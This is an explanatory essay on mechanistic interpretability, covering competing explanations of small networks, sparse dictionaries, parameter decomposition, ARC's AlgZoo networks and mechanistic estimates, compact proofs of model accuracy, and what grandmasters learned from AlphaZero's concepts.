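In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned the same task, and others that had learned the 720 permutations of six objects. The researchers also say they completely worked out the method, but they describe a different one. Their explanation uses subgroups, smaller groups inside the full group, and cosets, shifted copies of a subgroup. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects leave object 1 where it is, and these form a subgroup. The 24 that move object 1 to place 3 form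 one of its cosets.

Cosets can break the multiplication of two permutations into simple facts. If the first permutation moves object 1 to place 4, and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 3, together they move object 1 to place 3. This fact rules out 96 of the 120 candidates. A few more facts of the same kind leave only the right answer.

We can't tell from the logits which of the two accounts is right. The score from the 5-by-5 matrices counts the objects that c and ab send to the same place. Each such object corresponds to a coset that contains both c and ab, so a network that added one point to c's score for every coset of this kind that it shares with ab would produce exactly the same score. "Sign" can also be described in either way, because the even and odd permutations are the two cosets of a subgroup. The vectors for the permutations don't settle the question either,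 because we can calculate from a permutation's standard matrix whether it belongs to one of these cosets.

Researchers could get better evidence by replacing an input with another member of the same coset and checking whether an individual neuron's response changes. A neuron that detects a coset should respond equally to all 24 permutations in it, while one that responds to some general mixture of the numbers in the matrices would usually respond differently to each. Ideally, researchers would run this test on networks that both groups had analysed, because Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting points can learn different representations.

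Addition modulo 113 also helps to compare the accounts. Because 113 is prime, the group has no subgroups except itself and the number 0 alone, so exact cosets can't explain how networks do this task. Representation theory covers it, since the sines and cosines are entries of the representation matrices. To cover both tasks, the coset account would have to allow something looser than exact cosets, like the approximate remainders that McCracken and colleagues describe.

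Which account gives more insight also depends on the reader. The representation theory account is brief and works for every finite group, but it takes some mathematical training to follow. Almost anyone can follow the coset account by moving five objects around on a table.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even if the two accounts of permutations are compatible, other explanations may conflict. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such conflicts in networks small enough for a computer to try a very large number of explanations.

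Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A person can work out XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the right answer through different intermediate steps, so we would expect an explanation of the network to identify which one it uses.

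The team ran every possible circuit in the network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logical operations, such as "A and B", that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, and more than 45,000 in total. The total is large because the choices for each neuron multiply. Five neurons with three possible labels each, for example, give 243 combinations.

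They also started from two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A group counted as a match only if activation patching on its neurons had the effects the algorithm implied. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one labelled circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

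The count of circuits probably exaggerates the problem. A circuit passes if it gives the right outputs when the rest of the network is switched off, which doesn't show that the full network relies on it. The matches for algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they also had to pass a test of cause and effect. But an explanation can pass that test without accounting for the neurons it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria could help, but they doubt that a preference for simple explanations would be enough, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it involved one more neuron.

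They also consider the reply that having several valid explanations may be harmless. If each one lets us predict and control the network, we may not need to choose between them. For example, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics treat different quantities as basic but predict the same motion for an object.

This reply is convincing as long as the explanations make the same predictions about everything we want to do with the network. But suppose a neuron is essential in one explanation and absent from another. Both may fit every experiment so far and still predict different results for further training that changes that neuron. Anyone who plans to train the network further needs to know which explanation is right.

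The networks in this study are far simpler than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may not have the same problem. They argue that anyone who believes the problem would disappear in larger models should show why.

### What a dictionary of features leaves out

Explanations also differ in how much of the computation they cover. A sparse dictionary, which is a large collection of features of which only a few are active at once, describes a vector x inside a model as

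x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, f is how active that feature is, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the features miss.

Circuit diagrams use error terms to stand for the part of the computation that their features miss. A reader can see how an error term influences the answer, but not what it represents or how the model produced it. If a large share of the influence comes from error terms, the diagram explains little, even if all its features are readable.

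Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that many of these methods fit functions that differ in form from the original network. This makes it hard to relate a feature to the weights that compute it, to know which weights to edit, or to predict what will happen on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Researchers measure the error in dictionaries in different ways, so it is hard to say how much today's dictionaries miss. One way is to find the point in training when the original model predicted text as badly as it does with the dictionary in place. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one earlier result of this kind. When other researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, the model did only as well as it had after 10% of its training. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the result doesn't show how well newer dictionaries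 do.

A bigger dictionary can reduce the error without bringing us closer to the model's own method, since it may just split one broad feature into several narrow ones. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every example in its training data, which would reproduce the data without revealing any general pattern. Such splitting isn't inevitable. Gurnee and colleagues found similar features for the character count in dictionaries of three different sizes, although some features did split by line width.

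### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq and colleagues divide up a model's weights instead of its activity. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then divided each of its 24 weight matrices into simple pieces. These matrices contain only 28 million of the parameters, according to the team's forum post, *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*. The team didn't divide up the others, which convert tokens into vectors and the final vectors into logits.

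Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which looks for one pattern in the vector it receives and writes one pattern in response. Together, the pieces have to add up to the original matrix W:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here V is the pattern a piece reads, and U is the pattern it writes. For example, if V is (1, 2) and U is (3, 1), an input of (4, 5) gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 14, so the piece writes 14 × (3, 1) = (42, 14).

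Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the pieces sum exactly to the original network. In the full paper, the sum is exact only because it includes Δ, a leftover part for each matrix. Removing these leftovers raises the model's loss only slightly, from 2.71 to 2.72.

The method could have used up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were ever important to the model's output. When the team allowed up to four times as many, the number in use stayed about the same, which suggests that the method wasn't splitting pieces just because more were available. An average of 205 pieces matter at any one position in a text.

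The decomposition as a whole is not much shorter than the original. A piece of an attention matrix in this model contains 1,536 numbers, and a piece of an MLP matrix contains 3,840. The 9,972 pieces therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. Explaining a single prediction takes far fewer numbers, because it requires only 205 pieces, which contain fewer than 800,000 numbers in total.

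### Testing the pieces that should not matter

For each position in a text, a separate network estimates how important each piece of the decomposition is. Removing unimportant pieces should make no difference, whether all of them are removed or only some. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one gives the wrong answer, so both matter.

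The team therefore required the model to keep working when they removed any combination of the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they trained on random ones and on others found by an adversary, a search procedure that looks for the most damaging ones.

This requirement rules out one kind of false explanation. Someone could invent a piece for each text in the training data, chosen to produce the model's output on that text. Switching on only the right piece each time would reproduce those outputs perfectly, but the pieces would form a giant lookup table unrelated to the model's method. The adversary would show this by switching on pieces that belong to other texts, which would spoil the output.

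The table below shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces. The last column gives the share of its original training that the full model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftovers | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
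| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With the smallest set of pieces, the model typically gives the right token a probability about a quarter lower than before. This loss is larger than it seems, because the model needed most of its training to make that last improvement. The figures look good next to the 10% for GPT-4, since the team replaced all the matrices inside the layers rather than one layer. However, the two models differ so much in size that we can't conclude much from the comparison.

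The pieces did less well against an adversary that searched for damaging changes to the model. The team measured the divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's, which is zero for identical predictions. The adversary raised it to 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and to 25.3 after 160, when the altered model's predictions bore little relation to the original's. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal.

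Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every possible attack, because an adversary can sometimes combine tiny amounts of noise from many unused pieces. But they don't know how much resistance is enough. This matters because they hope to explain a model one prediction at a time and then combine the explanations. If pieces that are unimportant for one prediction can change it, the combined explanation may be wrong even though each part looked right.

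The team also compared their pieces with dictionaries of features for the same model. With the usual training methods, the pieces reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts. They no longer had a clear lead when the team trained both towards the same goal.

They tested readability by showing a language model several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. Once they ignored parts of very low importance, the rest did about as well as features from standard dictionaries. So a reader could find the parts of both decompositions equally meaningful without learning which decomposition is closer to how the decomposed model works.

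### Giving every emoticon a surprised face

The team also tested one label by editing the model. They found a piece in the third layer that matters at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not at a colon used as ordinary punctuation. They kept the pattern this piece reads but replaced the pattern it writes with one that strongly favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, as the label implied.

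The team compared this manual edit with LoRA, a common way to change a model's behaviour by training a small addition to its weights. With 947 examples, LoRA made the change with fewer side effects than the edit did. With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces that dealt only with emoticons. The edit shows that at least one piece does what its label describes, but not how many others do.

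*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has already prompted further work of this kind. The hackathon project *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* trains the same model by adjusting its pieces. Its author sees targeted, predictable editing as some evidence that the pieces capture real structure.

### Six pieces or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team looked for the pieces that it needs to make this prediction. When they searched without an adversary, they found only six, and these form two paths that are easy to understand:

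- Four pieces carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost".
- Two pieces respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun such as "her" more likely.

This explanation looks excellent because it is very short and its parts have sensible labels. The six pieces alone raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, and they also lead to "her" when the sentence is about a lady instead of a princess.

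But the explanation leaves out most of the pieces that matter. When an adversary chose what to do with the other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to promote "her", but not to hold back other parts of the model that would promote different words. When the team included an adversary in the search, they needed 150 pieces. Similarly, when the model had to close a bracket in "< u , v >", 14 pieces seemed to be enough without an adversary, but the team needed 158 with one.

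Some of the small sets of pieces did better than the complete model, which is suspicious because an explanation of why the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 should also explain why the probability isn't 0.895. According to the forum post, this casts doubt on the circuits that most other methods find, because those methods don't use an adversary either.

Goodfire's summary presents the two paths as the reason for the prediction, while the paper calls them only part of the computation. The paths are at least partly real, since the model's first choice became "his" when the team removed the piece that makes the largest direct contribution to "her". But the labels fit less well than the summary suggests. One piece on the path from "princess" responds to female names and also to various unrelated texts, especially scientific ones.

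For "The prince lost his crown", the team again found six pieces without using an adversary. The four that carry information forward from "prince" seem less specific to men than the four for "princess" are to women. When the team ran the sentence about the princess with only the six pieces found for the prince, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something in the sentence counts against it, which we would not expect from the labels.

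So readable labels don't show that a decomposition is right, even when the parts they describe produce the right answer. The set of 150 pieces is more trustworthy but also incomplete, since an adversary can still lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. The diagram connecting these pieces shows only how strongly each one influenced the others on this sentence. A person could not use it to calculate the model's answer without running the model, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand the whole diagram.

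## Why do networks with a few hundred weights still resist explanation?

A diagram with 150 pieces may be too much for a person to take in, but networks too small to pose this problem can also be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it has studied closely has 432, and ARC has failed to explain it fully, although all its weights would fit on one printed page.

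The network with 432 weights is a recurrent network, not a language model. It reads ten numbers one at a time and has to pick the position of the second largest. Unlike a transformer, it can't look back at earlier positions. It has only a short record of what it has read, which it updates with the same weights at every step. We therefore can't assume a transformer would do the task the same way.

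The case still matters because the list of this network's operations is complete, exact and short enough to read. If people still can't explain the network, the number of parts can't be the whole problem. ARC also argues that fully understanding a language model practically requires fully understanding these small networks, since language models can easily do the same tasks. That argument is less certain, because a larger model may do the same task in a more orderly way. The network for modular addition is far larger but much better understood.

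### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's average performance deduced from its weights rather than measured on samples. The estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses among ten positions, we might estimate before any analysis that it is right 10% of the time.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between deducing and sampling. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but we run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Someone who relies on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate can only be adjusted for the inputs we have checked, so if there are about a million possible inputs, it rises from 0 to about 0.0001. It can't reach 1 until someone identifies what in the network makes the output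 1. This would be unreasonable for everyday purposes, but the 100 identical outputs only suggest that there is a reason for them and don't show what it is.

The word "mechanistic" has no precise definition. One ARC researcher, writing in June 2026, gives the rule of thumb that we should never assume behaviour we haven't seen resembles behaviour we have. The rule also covers a network's parts, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, we can't assume they do so in general.

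ARC judges estimates in two ways. The first compares their squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p and we test it on N random inputs, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) / N

The network with 432 weights is right 95.3% of the time, so 1,000 test runs typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so all 1,000 take about 2.9 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate would have to be at least as accurate with the same number of multiplications. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimate's squared error over many altered copies.

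The second measure is surprise accounting, which asks how surprising the network's performance still is once we have the explanation. The unit is the bit, the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Its two halves feed into a final gate.

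| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, the result is as surprising as calling 256 coin tosses correctly in a row. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps alone, but together with the last pattern it shows that the two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them is always TRUE and the output is too.

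These totals depend on what we think the alternatives were. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if we assume that the sole alternative was an AND gate.

ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Each bit roughly halves the set of candidates. If an explanation leaves more surprise than that, it has probably missed something. A lookup table is good enough if a network has memorised a list of facts and nothing explains its answers with less surprise, so the standard does not always require an elegant rule.

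### A network with ten weights

The simplest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, so the second largest is just the smaller one. It has two neurons, A and B, which start at zero. ARC also built a version by hand, which updates the neurons as follows when it reads a number x:

new A = max(0, B − A + x)

new B = max(0, A − B − x)

The final logits are A − B for the first position and B − A for the second. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the neurons' values (A, B) are (3, 0) after the first number and (0, 2) after the second. The logits are then −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

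We can also see why it is always right. After the first number, A − B equals that number, whether positive or negative. After the second, A − B equals the second number minus the first. So the first position gets the higher logit exactly when the first number is smaller.

The trained network has ten weights with the same signs as the hand-built version, but their sizes differ. It makes a mistake on about 1 in 13,000 pairs of random numbers. ARC showed that if it reads x and then y, the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first always has the form

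D = ax − by

where a and b are positive. D should be positive when x is larger than y and negative when it is smaller. The values of a and b depend on which neurons are active, which divides the possible pairs into six regions. In four of these, D has the right sign as long as the correct one of a and b is larger.

The other two regions contain the pairs where x and y are nearly equal. In these regions, a and b must be almost equal. In the trained network, they match to within about 1 part in 2,048. If a is too large by that much, the network puts 3.000 and 3.001 in the wrong order. Pairs this close make up about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

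This account needs only a handful of calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. It also tells us which pairs the network gets wrong. To count the surprise, ARC added up the facts about the weights that had to turn out right:

- the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons was larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits)
- which of a and b was larger in each of four regions (4 bits)
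- the near-equality of a and b in two regions, at 11 bits each (22 bits).

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC considers it plausible that training needed about this much optimisation, since it probably had to make a and b almost equal. ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so its claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

Checking every region does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

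### What ARC could decode in the larger network

With 16 neurons and ten numbers to read, there are far too many regions to check. ARC instead looked for neurons that receive hardly any input from most of the others. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. After some rescaling, they do approximately this when the network reads x:

new n2 = n2 + n4

new n4 = max(0, x − n2 − n4)

Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons build on these two:

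new n7 = max(0, n2 + n4 − x)

new n6 = max(0, n2 − x)

new n1 = max(0, n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

If the sequence starts with 2, 5, 3 and 4, these formulas give the following values:

| Number read | n2 | n4 | n7 | n6 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is at 1 because the latest number, 4, is 1 below the maximum of 5. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the previous number, 3. The maximum is still 5, so neuron 6 is also at 1. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5, so the maximum drops to 4 and the neuron is at 0.

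ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. They are useful for the task because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second largest. A person probably wouldn't look for the second-largest number this way, but the method is easy to follow.

ARC then hand-built a 22-neuron network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is right 99% of the time, so these features are enough to do the task well.

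### Why the explanation stops there

The five neurons that ARC decoded have strong connections to only a few others. Most of the remaining 11 have many more connections, so there is no small group to start from. Describing neuron 1 already requires a formula that includes four other neurons. If a neuron depends on most of the 16, and each of those depended on most of the 16 one step earlier, substituting one formula into another soon produces an unusable expression.

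The hand-built network doesn't fill this gap, because ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. A one-to-one match is impossible, since the trained network has only 16 neurons. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* that recurrent networks that do the same task equally well can have strikingly different internal solutions. The hand-built network's success therefore doesn't show that the trained network works the same way. The hand-built network also makes far fewer mistakes, so we can't use it to explain why the trained network is wrong 4.7% of the time.

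The formulas are also approximations, and ARC has not worked out how much error they introduce. The error matters more for complex neurons, whose formulas depend on other neurons that ARC has also only approximated. If two numbers are close, a small error can change which position gets the highest logit. Without accounting for these errors, ARC can't use what it knows to adequately estimate the network's accuracy.

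*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* describes a contest to recover the secret rule that a small transformer had learned for labelling its inputs. It reports that the organiser marked the winning entry as solved, but with an asterisk. The winners had not written the rule out as a short program and argued that doing so was not tractable.

### What readers added

Several readers tried to explain the network after ARC released it. One found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. This adds neuron 8 to ARC's list, but the reader called the finding far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

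Another reader, Martin Keane, set every number except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the network makes mistakes because the other eight numbers interfere. Disabling almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy, so the neurons that ARC could not decode also contribute to the network's accuracy.

Keane also found that the network's record moves along a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller correction helps the network tell whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. Once we know which neurons are at zero at each step, the remaining computation is linear and we can combine all the steps into one matrix. However, the matrix is different for each ordered pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, and ten positions give 90 such pairs.

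These findings provide insight, especially into how the network represents position. But much of the analysis concerns simplified sequences with only one or two nonzero numbers, while the network's mistakes seem to depend on the other numbers. ARC asked whether the argument could become a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with further analysis but was not sure that it was what ARC had asked for.

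### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

We can also test an explanation by trying to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time.

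The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. If the numbers are 10, 12, 9 and 5, about 90% of the attention goes to 12, so the model answers 12.

The researchers used this account to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. The table shows averages for four of their 102 proof strategies.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
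|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without a refinement for parts that barely vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The first strategy requires no understanding, but the model has to process all 16.8 million possible sequences. The second needs about four million times fewer operations. It works because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. For the sequence 5, 9, 12, 10, if neither 5 nor 9 can overturn the right answer when it alone fills the spare places, a mixture of the two can't either.

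The last column shows how many numbers we would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. The first strategy uses no such assumptions, so it needs 64 logits for each sequence, about a billion in total. The shorter proofs leave much less unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was also better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

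However, the shortest proofs guarantee far less than the models achieve. A proof must allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but in the worst case it is 100. The attention pattern in these models comes from several matrices multiplied together, and a single simple pattern describes the product very well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined as badly as possible, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

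Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a person could follow for why random errors in a network don't build up. If so, a network is accurate partly just because its errors follow no pattern, and the absence of a pattern is very hard to prove.

### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC supported this work but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but we have good reason to expect it because we have seen no sign that any digit is more common than the others. ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning. It assumes that there is no structure until someone points some out, and then revises its estimates. For the same transformers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

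ARC has since concentrated on algorithms that calculate estimates without a person interpreting the network. In 2026, it reported success with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. The algorithm in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out approximate averages, variances and more complex statistics for one layer after another, without ever running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It still often took longer than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to make the program fast.

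These methods break down as networks become deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve them.

This does not solve the network with 432 weights, which is both trained and recurrent. Training can make particular complex statistics important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones, even when their weights are random. Recurrent networks use the same weights at every step, which makes interesting structure much more likely to arise by chance.

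In June 2026, an ARC researcher admitted that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves identifying structure and using it in an estimate, and added that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag". *Returning to ARC*, written in August by ARC's returning executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director thinks is less likely than not.

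### Is the standard too strict?

One reasonable objection is that a person can have insight into a network without being able to estimate its accuracy. For example, "It attends most to the largest number and copies it" is a short description of the transformers that name the largest number. It predicts nearly every answer, suggests what to change inside the model and explains why the method works. The description is still just as informative even though the proofs that rely on it most heavily guarantee only 70% accuracy.

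Insight does not require full understanding in ARC's sense. Someone who can explain most of a network's behaviour has learned a lot, even if many bits of surprise remain. ARC now puts more effort into matching sampling, which it generally considers easier than full understanding.

A good estimate is also neither necessary nor sufficient for insight. An algorithm could estimate a network's accuracy very well without teaching anyone how the network works, and ARC's standard allows explanations that people can't read.

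The standard is good at exposing gaps in an explanation. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* praises it for giving the field a clearer goal than it had before. To produce an estimate, a person who has found sensible formulas for five neurons must also consider how often the rest of the network spoils the result. Without that requirement, they could easily feel that they already understood the network. The explanation of the ten-weight network attributes its mistakes to near-ties, and the share of near-ties gives the error rate. Nobody has an explanation of this kind for the larger network.

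An estimate is most valuable for failures that are too rare to show up in samples. ARC gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate its probability directly, but only about three million if we knew this structure and measured each condition separately. Anyone who wants to rule out such failures has good reason to ask for more than a general idea of how a model works.

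Even by a more lenient standard, the network with 432 weights would not count as successfully explained. We can predict how neurons 2 and 4 will respond to an untried sequence, and how a change to neuron 4 will affect neurons 6, 7 and 1. We cannot predict which position the network will choose, or how that change will affect its answer. Five neurons have brief formulas, but most of the others have no comparably brief account. The hand-built network shows why leave-one-out maxima are useful, but it does not show why the trained network succeeds on most sequences and fails on the rest.

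The network may still have a short explanation. Few people have tried to find one, and the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku made little progress until the researchers looked for the right quantity. Keane's spiral may be a step towards such an explanation. But any successful explanation must cover the densely connected neurons and the interference from the eight smaller numbers, which is where the network's mistakes seem to arise.

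## Is the obstacle in the model or in the human reader?

People may struggle to explain a network such as ARC's because they lack the concepts to describe what its neurons do, because researchers are studying its parts without finding out how they work together, or because the network has no short description in any terms. People could address the first problem by learning new concepts and the second by changing their methods, but they can't shorten a description that is already as short as possible.

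### Concepts that people don't have

evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, summarised the thinking of one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability. The username belongs to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and Olah called the summary "pretty accurate". Olah expected a model's concepts to become crisper, and easier for people to recognise, as the model approached human ability. Models far beyond that level would use increasingly alien concepts.

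One reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, would fall on this scale. Olah speculated that it must use abstractions that human players lack. He added that even ordinary image models do this, and that studying them had taught him a lot about telling dogs apart. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with some effort. More alien abstractions would take more and more work to master, but would still be extremely useful to anyone who did.

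On this view, a model with alien concepts takes a lot of work to understand, but people can still do it. Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could read and understand. The code would be faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel.

Another reader, Wei Dai, asked what "faithful" meant and suggested trying the idea on a network with about 100 neurons. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original without affecting accuracy. This definition isn't sufficient, since ARC's hand-built network is even more accurate than the trained one but doesn't explain it. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so even a small network can be hard to translate.

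The researcher Daniel Filan later reviewed the post and found the evidence for Olah's optimism weak. It came from image classifiers, whose concepts seemed to get closer to human ones as the classifiers improved. Filan pointed out that a model with familiar concepts may still be hard to read, just as neuroscientists can't recover all the details of people's concepts from the brain's wiring. Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play, but Filan knew of nothing new about Go that anyone had learned by looking inside one.

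### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They looked for directions in the network's activity that could represent the ideas behind AlphaZero's plans. They kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system could learn the concept from examples.

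The team then turned the concepts into puzzles for four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each player first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

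| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's calculations | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the sensible one. The detour takes an extra move, but it tempts Black to advance the pawn, which weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up its queen, the most valuable piece, and still have the better position. Without the detour, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles and two in the last four.

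Strong players already know the ideas in this plan, such as provoking pawns and sacrificing queens, and the player understood the point of the detour after seeing the calculations. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it applies to a position. For example, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. If so, much of what seems alien in its play is an unusual combination of concepts that people already have.

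However, the experiment is small. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four saw AlphaZero's calculations, so we can't tell how much practice alone would have helped, or whether they learned particular concepts rather than just getting used to AlphaZero's style. The later puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one.

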